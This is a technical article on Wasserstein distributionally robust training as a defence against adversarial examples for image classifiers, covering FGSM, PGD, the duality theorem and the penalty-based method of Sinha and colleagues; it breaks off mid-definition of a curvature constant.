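# Distributionally robust training against adversarial examples, and what limits its robustness radius

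## Adversarial examples and the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training trains a machine-learning model to do well on the worst data distribution within some distance of the one behind its training data. The idea comes from operations research, where people used it for decisions such as how much stock to order or how to divide a portfolio when they knew the demand or returns only roughly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi applied it to neural networks as a defence against adversarial examples in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), which was presented as a talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. Unlike most defences of its time, their method comes with proofs, but these cover only small perturbations.

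An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be so small that the two versions look identical to a human, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes this in its definition. The best-known example began with a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then classified the picture as a gibbon with high confidence (recounted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

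Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such a neighbour for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The networks tolerated random noise much better. When the team added so much of it to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth of that size, in directions chosen to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero.

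Direction matters so much because an image has very many coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which scores an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w^\top x$. If an attacker moves each of the $n$ coordinates by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the score shifts by about a thousand times $m$, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise mostly cancels in the same sum. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

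Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation: choose the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is a training example (an image together with its label) and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The recipe works very well for finding classifiers that make few mistakes on fresh data from the same source. But the sum contains only the points $z_i$ themselves. Two networks can have the same average loss while one of them misclassifies an image a hair's breadth away from every training image, and the objective has no way of telling them apart. If resistance to such neighbours is wanted, the training procedure has to ask for it.

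### Two kinds of defence in 2017

The obvious way to ask is to generate adversarial examples during training and train on those too. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their search for each example was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues made it cheap with the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

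Here $x$ is the image and $y$ its label. They gave half the weight in the loss to clean images and half to perturbed ones, which they kept regenerating as the network changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so the gain came from searching for harmful perturbations, not from adding noise. But when the network did misclassify an adversarial example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

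One gradient step is also a crude search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and others, who took several smaller steps, clipped the result so that it stayed within $\epsilon$ of the original, and obtained better attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this iterated search the centre of a training method. They wrote down the goal first:

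$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, in their case all those that change no coordinate by more than $\epsilon$. To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent on the negative loss (PGD). The search begins at a random point in the allowed box, steps uphill, and pulls the point back in whenever a step leaves the box. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests, and their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%.

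The search may miss the true worst case, because the loss, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks and the search can in principle stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around individual images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had very similar heights. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, and they concede that isolated peaks with much higher loss could exist. Caution was warranted because defences in this field often failed soon after publication. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that an attack defeated defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. They add that several defences accepted at the same 2018 conference relied on gradient masking, which hid useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, and that attackers soon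 found ways around them.

Formal verification, the alternative, takes a finished network and one input, and either proves that no perturbation within a given size changes the label or finds one that does. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Each unit is in one of two states, so a naive method has to examine up to $2^n$ combinations for $n$ units. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting into cases only when necessary. But verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

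Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex handled networks with 300 units, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of these networks had five inputs, whereas an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five input points, and for one of them the proof for the largest perturbation size took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. The implementation also used floating-point arithmetic, so it could not fully guarantee that its results were free of rounding errors.

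In 2017, a practitioner could have a defence that scaled or one with a guarantee, but rarely both. Researchers had some success replacing the exact verification problem with easier convex approximations, but Sinha and colleagues doubted that these would scale to large networks. They sought a compromise between scalability and guarantees, and based it on distributionally robust optimisation.

### A game over distributions

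Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a game with two players. A learner picks the parameters $\theta$. An adversary, who sees $\theta$, picks a probability distribution $P$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$ that both sides know in advance, and the learner pays the expected loss under that distribution. The learner therefore wants

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

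where $Z$ is a random example drawn from $P$ and "sup" means the highest value the adversary can reach or approach. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, in which a newsvendor must decide how much to order while knowing only the mean and the variance of demand.

The outcome of the game depends on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the distribution of the training data, the adversary has no choice and the game reduces to empirical risk minimisation. If it contains every distribution, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst possible input and no model can do well. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call for a set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence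 but small enough to exclude pathological ones. A natural choice is a ball of all distributions within some radius of the observed one, which requires a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is built from a transport cost $c(z, z_0)$, which measures how hard it is for the adversary to move a single data point from $z_0$ to $z$. The cost is zero if the point doesn't move, and the usual choice is the squared Euclidean distance, $c(z, z_0) = \|z - z_0\|^2$. For classification, Sinha and colleagues make the cost infinite whenever the label changes, so the adversary can alter a picture of a panda but cannot change its label to "gibbon".

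To get from points to distributions, Kuhn and colleagues suggest picturing each distribution as a pile of sand. A coupling is a plan for turning one pile into the other: it specifies how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs $(Z, Z')$ in which $Z$ on its own follows $P$ and $Z'$ on its own follows $Q$. Many plans produce the same final pile, some of them wasteful. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest one:

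$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_M\big[c(Z, Z')\big],$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings of $P$ and $Q$.

Suppose three training points lie on a line at 0, 2 and 5, each with probability 1/3, and the adversary wants a distribution with equal weight on 1, 2 and 5. One plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and leaves the rest in place. Under squared-distance cost, its total is $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. Another plan moves the mass at 0 to 2 and the mass at 2 to 1, which gives the same distribution with a total of $(4 + 1 + 0)/3 = 5/3$. No plan has a lower total than the first, so the Wasserstein distance under this cost is 1/3.

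The radius $\rho$ of a Wasserstein ball is then the largest average transport cost the adversary is allowed. With $\rho = 1/3$, the adversary in the example can move one point by 1, or all three by about 0.58, since $0.58^2 \approx 1/3$. Because the cost is a squared distance, $\sqrt{\rho}$ is comparable to ordinary distances, and many authors use "Wasserstein distance" only for the square root.

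The shared budget is the main difference from the threat model of Mądry and colleagues, which gives each image its own limit $\epsilon$ and doesn't let the attacker transfer the unused part to another image. The Wasserstein adversary can leave most images alone and heavily perturb the few where doing so raises the loss most. A bound on the average loss under this adversary therefore does not by itself guarantee that any particular image is safe.

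### Why moving points suits this threat better than reweighting them

Much of the DRO literature uses f-divergences instead of the Wasserstein distance. These measures compare two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the same point. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for discrete distributions is $\sum_z q(z) \log \big(q(z)/p(z)\big)$. It is infinite if $Q$ puts any probability on a point where the data distribution $P$ has none. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a training set therefore contains only reweightings of the training points, so the adversary can change how much each image counts but cannot introduce a new one.

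In the three-point example, moving the point at 0 to 1 is a small change in Wasserstein terms, but no Kullback–Leibler ball, however large, contains the result. Dropping the point at 2 and doubling the weight on 0 has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.46 but a transport cost of 4/3, four times the radius used above. For some problems the second kind of change matters more, for instance when a group of people is rarer in the training data than in the world. It is nearly irrelevant to adversarial examples, because an adversary who can only reweight the training data cannot produce an image outside it, such as the panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon.

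Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, because a continuous distribution puts no probability on any individual training point. A Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions, and with a suitable radius it contains the true one with high confidence.

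Kuhn and colleagues note that some f-divergences, such as the usual (Pearson) chi-squared divergence, confine the adversary to the observed points, but that total variation and the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence do not, unless the modeller adds that restriction, as the literature often does. Lifting the restriction does not help much here. The total variation distance between the original three points and the altered set is 1/3 whether the point at 0 moves to 1 or to 1,000. A measure that assigns the same distance to an invisible change to an image as to replacing it with another image cannot capture how small a perturbation is, and adversarial examples depend on small perturbations.

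### From convex losses to deep networks

Wasserstein balls were considered hard to compute with because the adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions. The earlier methods that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe relied on global optimisation, which took considerable effort and did not guarantee finding the optimum. They showed that the worst case over a Wasserstein ball equals the optimum of a finite convex programme, which standard software can solve, provided that the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data. For some piecewise linear losses, this is a linear programme.

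According to Kuhn and colleagues, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) found a still simpler form for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The worst-case loss is the ordinary average loss plus the radius times a measure of how steeply the loss can change with the input. (This result uses the plain distance as the cost, not its square.) For a linear model that steepness is just a norm of the weights, so robust training takes hardly more computation than ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had found something similar for the fast gradient sign attack, against which logistic regression has a closed form where $\epsilon$ multiplies the sum of the absolute weights. Such reformulations rest on duality results, equations that replace the search over distributions with a search over individual points. Blanchet and Murthy (2019),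 also in Kuhn and colleagues' account, extended these results to very general spaces of data.

These reformulations run into two problems with deep networks. First, the loss is no longer convex in $\theta$, so the learner cannot count on finding the best parameters, though ordinary training has the same problem and still works well enough. The second problem is more serious: the loss is not concave in the input either. Duality still turns the search over distributions into a search over perturbed images, but that search now has many local maxima, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The same obstacle stopped formal verification, and training would face it at every step, for every image in the batch.

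Sinha and colleagues replaced the prescribed radius with a penalty on how far the adversary moves the data. They did so because, with a large enough penalty and smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, the adversary's problem has a single maximum that gradient ascent finds quickly. Their stated aim was an efficient procedure with rigorous guarantees for "small to moderate" robustness, enough to cover perturbations that people cannot see. In their implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as empirical risk minimisation, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

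## Replacing the radius by a penalty on movement

A radius $\rho$ limits the adversary's average transport cost to at most $\rho$. A penalty instead lets the adversary move the data any distance, but subtracts $\gamma$ from its gain for each unit of transport cost. Sinha and colleagues train against the penalized adversary because the penalty splits one search over all distributions into many small searches, one at each data point.

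What the adversary can gain from a single point $z_0$ is the robust surrogate,

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big\}.$$

The surrogate is never lower than the ordinary loss at $z_0$, because the penalty for not moving is zero. If $\gamma$ is very large, few moves raise the loss by more than the penalty, so the surrogate is close to the ordinary loss. If $\gamma$ is zero, the surrogate is the highest loss at any point, regardless of $z_0$.

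### Why the search splits up

A duality theorem connects the price to the budget. For any reference distribution $Q$ (in training, the observed data) and any radius $\rho > 0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the worst expected loss within the radius. The right side contains no search over distributions at all, only an average of surrogates and a single number $\gamma$ to tune. For a fixed $\gamma$ there is a companion result,

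$$\sup_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma W_c(P,Q)\Big\}=\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)],$$

and its right side is what the 2018 method minimises over $\theta$. Blanchet and Murthy had proved the theorem in greater generality. Sinha and colleagues add a shorter proof for costs that are continuous and convex.

Half of the theorem takes two lines. By the definition of the surrogate, every possible move from $z_0$ to $z$ satisfies $\ell(\theta;z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Average this over the cheapest plan for turning $Q$ into $P$, and the result is

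$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma W_c(P,Q)\le\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\rho .$$

So every $\gamma$ gives an upper bound on the worst case at every radius, whatever the shape of the loss.

The harder half is that the best $\gamma$ closes the gap. This holds even for a deep network, whose loss has many separate peaks. The adversary chooses a distribution, and the expected loss is linear in the distribution, so a half-and-half mixture of $P_1$ and $P_2$ has an expected loss halfway between theirs, however irregular $\ell$ is as a function of the image. The transport cost $W_c(P,Q)$ is convex in $P$, and the unaltered data have zero transport cost, so they satisfy the constraint strictly. Under these conditions, standard duality theory lets one replace the constraint with a penalty and exchange the supremum and the infimum.

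The adversary now maximises expected loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost of the cheapest plan. Subtracting a minimum is the same as maximising the negative, so the adversary can choose the plan directly and let it determine the distribution. The plan only has to start from $Q$. In the sand pile picture, the plan assigns each grain a destination, and each destination can be chosen independently of the others. Each grain therefore goes where its loss minus $\gamma$ times its cost is highest, and the total is the average of the surrogates.

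Kuhn and colleagues call the search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem". In general, duality replaces its infinitely many variables with finitely many variables under infinitely many constraints. Here the variables are $\gamma$ and one number $s_i$ for each data point, and the constraints require $s_i$ to be at least $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_i)$ for every $z$. We still have to maximize this expression over all $z$, but we can now use gradient ascent on the images.

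### Where each point goes

The destination of a point is the adversary's transport map,

$$T_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\underset{z}{\operatorname{argmax}}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

With $n$ training points, the worst distribution consists of the $n$ displaced points $T_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$, each with probability $1/n$. The average cost of getting them there is the achieved radius:

$$\hat\rho_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(T_\gamma(\theta;z_i),z_i\big).$$

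This also equals the Wasserstein distance between the displaced data and the original data, because no other plan produces the same displaced points with less average movement. If one did, the adversary would have the same expected loss with a smaller penalty, and its net gain would exceed the average surrogate, which the theorem rules out.

For the squared Euclidean cost, setting the derivative to zero shows that the displacement $T_\gamma(\theta;z_0)-z_0$ equals the gradient of the loss at the destination divided by $2\gamma$. A point therefore moves farther when this gradient is larger and stays where it is when the gradient is zero. When $\gamma$ is large enough for the maximum to be unique, the achieved radius is zero only if the loss has zero gradient at practically every data point. Sinha and colleagues remark that any loss that is not completely insensitive to the data therefore yields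 some robustness.

In a made-up example with 100 data points, the loss at point $i$ rises with constant slope $g_i$ as the point moves in the worst direction. Moving the point by $d$ raises its loss by $g_i d$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma d^2$, so the gain minus the penalty is largest at $d = g_i/(2\gamma)$. If every slope is 1 and $\gamma=5$, every point moves 0.1, the achieved radius is 0.01, and the average loss rises by 0.1.

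The duality formula holds for the same numbers. For a prescribed radius of 0.01, the right side of the theorem exceeds the ordinary average loss by $0.01\gamma+1/(4\gamma)$. This excess is 0.125 at both $\gamma=10$ and $\gamma=2.5$, and its minimum is 0.1, at $\gamma=5$. That minimum equals the increase in average loss that the adversary causes.

### Keeping the adversary away from the labels

For an example $z=(x,y)$ with features $x$ and label $y$, the infinite cost on label changes takes the form

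$$c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=c_x(x,x_0)+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y_0\},$$

where the last term is zero if the labels agree. Any candidate with a different label now contributes minus infinity to the surrogate, so the supremum ignores it and runs over the features alone:

$$\phi_\gamma\big(\theta;(x_0,y_0)\big)=\sup_{x}\big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\gamma c_x(x,x_0)\big\}.$$

A transport plan of finite cost cannot move any probability from one label to another, so every distribution the adversary can reach has the same share of each class as the training data.

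The theorem assumes a continuous cost, which rules out one that jumps to infinity. Sinha and colleagues note that their results carry over with minor changes, and the two-line half of the proof does not use continuity. They also model attacks on part of an image by assigning infinite cost to changing any pixel outside a small region, so the adversary can only put a patch inside it. For regression, where the label is a measurement and may be slightly wrong, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, suggest a different cost that allows the label to change.

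### What a fixed penalty gives up

The theorem takes the best $\gamma$ for a given radius. Sinha and colleagues instead fix $\gamma$ before training and accept whatever radius comes out. For the parameters at hand nothing is lost, because the displaced data are exactly the worst distribution within $\hat\rho_n(\theta)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\hat\rho_n(\theta)=\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\hat\rho_n(\theta)}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

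where $\hat P_n$ is the distribution of the training data. The certificate that comes with the method relies on this equality. But nobody chose $\hat\rho_n(\theta)$, and it changes whenever $\theta$ does.

Suppose training halves all the slopes in the example, from 1 to 0.5. With $\gamma$ still at 5, each point moves 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the achieved radius drops from 0.01 to 0.0025. So for a fixed $\gamma$, the adversary weakens as the model becomes more robust. Somebody who needs protection against a specific average perturbation must train, measure the radius, adjust $\gamma$ and train again.

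The penalty also changes the training objective. For small moves, a fixed radius adds approximately $\sqrt\rho$ times the root-mean-square slope to the average loss, while a fixed penalty coefficient $\gamma$ adds approximately the mean squared slope divided by $4\gamma$. Halving every slope halves the first term and cuts the second to a quarter, so the pressure to flatten the loss further fades sooner with a fixed penalty.

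Adjusting $\gamma$ may also fail to reach some radii. Suppose a single data point lies at distance 1 from a boundary where the loss jumps from 0 to 1. Moving the point to the boundary incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ and raises the loss by 1, so the adversary leaves it in place when $\gamma$ is above 1 and moves it the whole distance when $\gamma$ is below 1. The achieved radius therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as $\gamma$ falls below 1. An adversary with a prescribed radius of 0.5 would move half of the point's probability to the boundary and leave the other half in place. The penalty allows this split only at $\gamma = 1$, where moving and staying are equally good and the split is arbitrary. Losses without such jumps don't have this problem once $\gamma$ is large enough.

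Giving up the radius is a greater sacrifice if the user had one in mind. In *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023) point out that the radius of a distributional ball is hard to specify. If it is too small, the ball may miss the true distribution, and the worst case is no longer an upper bound on the true loss. If it is too large, the bound is very loose. They are concerned with data that represent the population imperfectly, where the right radius is unknown and a penalty is hardly more arbitrary. A radius is easier to choose for adversarial examples, since one can at least look at a perturbed image and judge whether the change is visible. A value of $\gamma$ can't be judged this way until someone has measured the perturbations it produces.

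One could also keep the radius and adjust $\gamma$ together with $\theta$ during training, since both are now variables of the same minimisation. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) do this in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*. They prove that if the loss never rises more steeply than $G$ per unit of distance, the best $\gamma$ under squared Euclidean cost is at most $G/\sqrt\rho$, so the search need not go higher. In the example with all slopes equal to 1 and a radius of 0.01, this bound is 10 and the best value is 5.

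The ceiling falls as the prescribed radius grows, which is why Sinha and colleagues did not take the same approach. Their guarantees need a $\gamma$ that is large compared with the curvature of the loss, and a procedure that set $\gamma$ to match a large radius would make it too small. Liu and colleagues avoid that condition by replacing the maximum over perturbed points with a smooth average that favours high losses, but their results about the solution their algorithm finds are weaker.

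### A limit per image, a shared budget and a price

PGD adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, is also a game against a worst-case distribution, although they didn't write it that way. The infinity-order Wasserstein distance depends on a transport plan's longest move instead of its average cost. It is the smallest distance for which some plan moves no point farther. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ in this distance around the data distribution contains the distributions that one can reach without moving any point by more than $\epsilon$. The adversary does the most damage within the ball by moving each image to the point of highest loss within $\epsilon$ of it, and PGD adversarial training minimizes the average of those losses. Bai and colleagues credit the observation to Staib and Jegelka (2017).

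The name comes from a family of distances in which the cost of a move is its length to the power $p$, and the distance is the $p$-th root of the average cost. Suppose the budget in this distance is 0.1 and the adversary uses all of it on one point in a hundred. At $p=2$, which is the squared cost used so far with $\sqrt\rho=0.1$, that point can move 1. At $p=4$ it can move 0.32, and at $p=10$ only 0.16. As $p$ grows without limit, the point's maximum movement shrinks to 0.1, and leaving the other 99 points in place no longer lets this one move farther.

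An average squared budget of 0.01 thus lets every point move by 0.1, one point in a hundred move by 1, or one in ten thousand move by 10. The adversary's best choice depends on where the loss is steep. The table continues the example with 100 points, and every adversary in it has the same nominal strength. The figures after the semicolons are increases in the average loss.

| Slope of the loss | Limit of 0.1 per point | Average squared budget of 0.01 | Penalty $\gamma=5$ |
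|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every point | all move 0.1; 0.1 | all move 0.1; 0.1 | all move 0.1; 0.1 |
| 10 at one point, 0 elsewhere | one moves 0.1; 0.01 | one moves 1; 0.1 | one moves 1; 0.1 |
| 0.5 at every point | all move 0.1; 0.05 | all move 0.1; 0.05 | all move 0.05; 0.025 |

When one point is much more vulnerable than the rest, the shared movement budget raises the loss ten times as much as the per-point limit does. The penalty on movement reproduces the effect of the shared budget only until the slopes of the loss change.

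A penalty on movement is also more practical for training than a budget shared across images. With a shared budget, how far the adversary should move one image depends on all the others, which is awkward when training uses a small batch at a time. With a fixed penalty weight, as with a fixed limit on each image, the adversary can handle each image separately.

An adversary who moves every point within a transport cost of $\rho$ has also kept the average within $\rho$. The shared budget therefore includes everything that the limit per point permits, and the risks are ordered accordingly:

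$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{z:\,c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)].$$

With squared Euclidean cost, the ball on the left has radius $\epsilon=\sqrt\rho$. A model whose loss stays low under the shared budget also has a low average loss under PGD's threat model at that $\epsilon$. The converse fails, as the second row of the table shows. The chain also holds for a data set of one image, where it bounds that image's loss over all perturbations within the ball.

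To compare their method with PGD adversarial training, Sinha and colleagues first trained with a fixed $\gamma$, then measured the achieved radius and set $\epsilon^2=\hat\rho_n$ for the competing method. This allows both adversaries the same root-mean-square distance, which is probably the fairest simple choice, but it does not make them equally strong. On the model used to measure the achieved radius, the penalised adversary raises the average loss at least as much as an adversary with a limit of $\epsilon$ per image, because it can move some images further than others. On another model it can be the weaker of the two, as in the third row of the table.

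### How much the shared budget matters in practice

Bai and colleagues worked out what the order $p$ does to an attack when the budget $\delta$ is small (with squared cost, $\delta=\sqrt\rho$). The worst average loss rises by approximately

$$\delta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbations (for Euclidean distance, again the Euclidean norm). At $p=2$, $q$ is also 2 and the bracket is the root-mean-square gradient. At $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1 and the bracket is the plain average. The two coincide if all gradients are equally large and drift apart as they become more uneven.

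The best distance to move each image is proportional to its gradient norm to the power $q-1$. For $p=2$, images with larger gradients move further, in the same proportions as under a fixed penalty. For $p=\infty$, the power is zero and every image moves the full $\delta$. If the norm also caps the change in each pixel, the attack becomes the fast gradient sign method, and its repeated version becomes PGD. Whether movement can be shared among images is therefore a separate choice from whether it can be shared among the pixels of an image. Mądry and colleagues allow neither kind of sharing, while Sinha and colleagues allow both by using a squared Euclidean penalty.

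Bai and colleagues then attacked leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers hardened against attacks with a limit per image. They used CIFAR-10 and gave both kinds of adversary the same $\delta$. With a cap of 8/255 on the change in any pixel, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks. It fell to 45.46% when the budget was shared between images. With Euclidean perturbations of size 1/2, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. AutoAttack searches more thoroughly than the shared-budget attack, so the true difference may well be larger.

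When the shared-budget attack used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as its objective, accuracy under the pixel cap was 61.32%, higher than under the supposedly weaker adversary. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so the attack used budget on images the network already misclassified. Bai and colleagues switched to a loss that is zero for every misclassified image, and accuracy then dropped as predicted, to the lower figures above.

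This is a reason for some caution about training against a shared budget or a penalty on movement. The adversary in the 2018 method maximises the training loss too, and it moves points furthest where the loss is steep. For cross-entropy, that tends to be where the network is already unsure or wrong, so images that the network classifies correctly and confidently tend to be moved less. The inequality between the risks still holds, but it concerns the average loss, which an adversary can raise substantially without producing new errors.

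Bai and colleagues also say that earlier papers used a distributional adversary to motivate their training methods but tested them against attacks with a separate limit for each image. This is largely true of the misclassification rates in the 2018 paper, though Sinha and colleagues also measured the test loss under their own penalised adversary. The first-order formula is accurate only for small budgets. At 8/255, the lower bound that Bai and colleagues derive from it exceeded the measured robustness of some networks.

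### Frameworks that contain all of these adversaries

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds a close connection between distributional robustness over Wasserstein balls and the usual adversarial training objective, but no comparably strong connection for f-divergences. The weaker connection fits the earlier point that reweighting training images cannot create a perturbed one.

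A plain Wasserstein ball still leaves out some widely used methods. TRADES, which Zhang and others proposed in 2019, trains on

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output and $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and stability. The last term compares the output on the perturbed image with the output on the original. A distribution of perturbed images does not record which original each of them came from, so no expected loss under such a distribution can express this term.

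*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a new transport cost and a new family of risk functions. PGD adversarial training, TRADES and a related method, MART, are all special cases of the resulting framework. Bai and colleagues later gave a simpler formulation, in which the adversary chooses the coupling (the whole transport plan) and the loss depends on both ends of each move. With the infinity-order distance and a suitable loss, this formulation gives the TRADES objective.

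The framework also suggests new methods, which come from relaxing the per-image limit in any of the old ones. Bui and colleagues report that the relaxed versions were more robust than the originals in extensive experiments. For the general problem, Bai and colleagues call exact training on either the plain or the extended objective computationally infeasible, so they used first-order approximations. They proposed two training methods based on these approximations but didn't test them. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) extends the approach and builds training methods on it.

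Related work uses "distributional" in another sense. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020), the adversary learns a probability distribution of perturbations around each image, and an entropy term keeps it from settling on a single attack. The aim was to train models that also withstand attacks not used in training. The adversary cannot perturb one image less in order to perturb another more, so the limit still applies to each image separately.

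Liu and colleagues give the broadest formulation, which covers both Wasserstein robustness and adversarial training. It minimises, over the model's parameters, the expectation of a maximum taken separately at each data point. For a shared budget of any finite order, the minimisation is also over $\gamma$, and the maximum is of the penalised loss. This penalty form does not apply at infinite order, because the constraint there limits the movement of every point rather than the average, and no single penalty weight can replace it. PGD adversarial training fits the formulation directly, with the maximum taken over the ball around each image.

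## Training by stochastic gradient descent, and the condition it needs

Because a fixed $\gamma$ lets the adversary treat each example separately, training can go through the data one example (or one small batch) at a time, as ordinary stochastic gradient descent does. Sinha and colleagues call their procedure Algorithm 1, and refer to it as WRM in their experiments. Step $t$ has three parts:

1. Draw an example $z^t$ from the training data.
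2. Find a point $\hat z^t$ where $\ell(\theta^t;z)-\gamma c(z,z^t)$ is within $\tau$ of its highest value.
3. Move the parameters a little way downhill on the loss at that point: $\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\alpha_t\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^t;\hat z^t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size.

Part 3 is an ordinary training step on an altered example. The extra work is in part 2, which uses gradient ascent starting from the original example. If $z_0$ is that example and the cost is the squared Euclidean distance, one ascent step with step size $\eta$ is

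$$z_{k+1}=z_k+\eta\big(\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_k)-2\gamma(z_k-z_0)\big).$$

The loss gradient moves the image towards higher loss, while the penalty pulls it back towards the original, more strongly the further it has moved. The penalty has no pull at the start, so the first step follows the loss gradient alone. PGD adversarial training instead lets the image move freely until it reaches the edge of the ball. Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps per example.

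This algorithm can run with any $\gamma$, but its guarantees assume that ascent gets close to the highest point. In general, ascent may stop at a lower peak nearby. A large enough $\gamma$ leaves only one peak.

### When the search has a single peak

The curvature constant $L$ measures how fast the loss gradient can change as the input changes. It is the smallest number for which

$$\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z)-\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z')\|\le L\,\|z-z'\|$$

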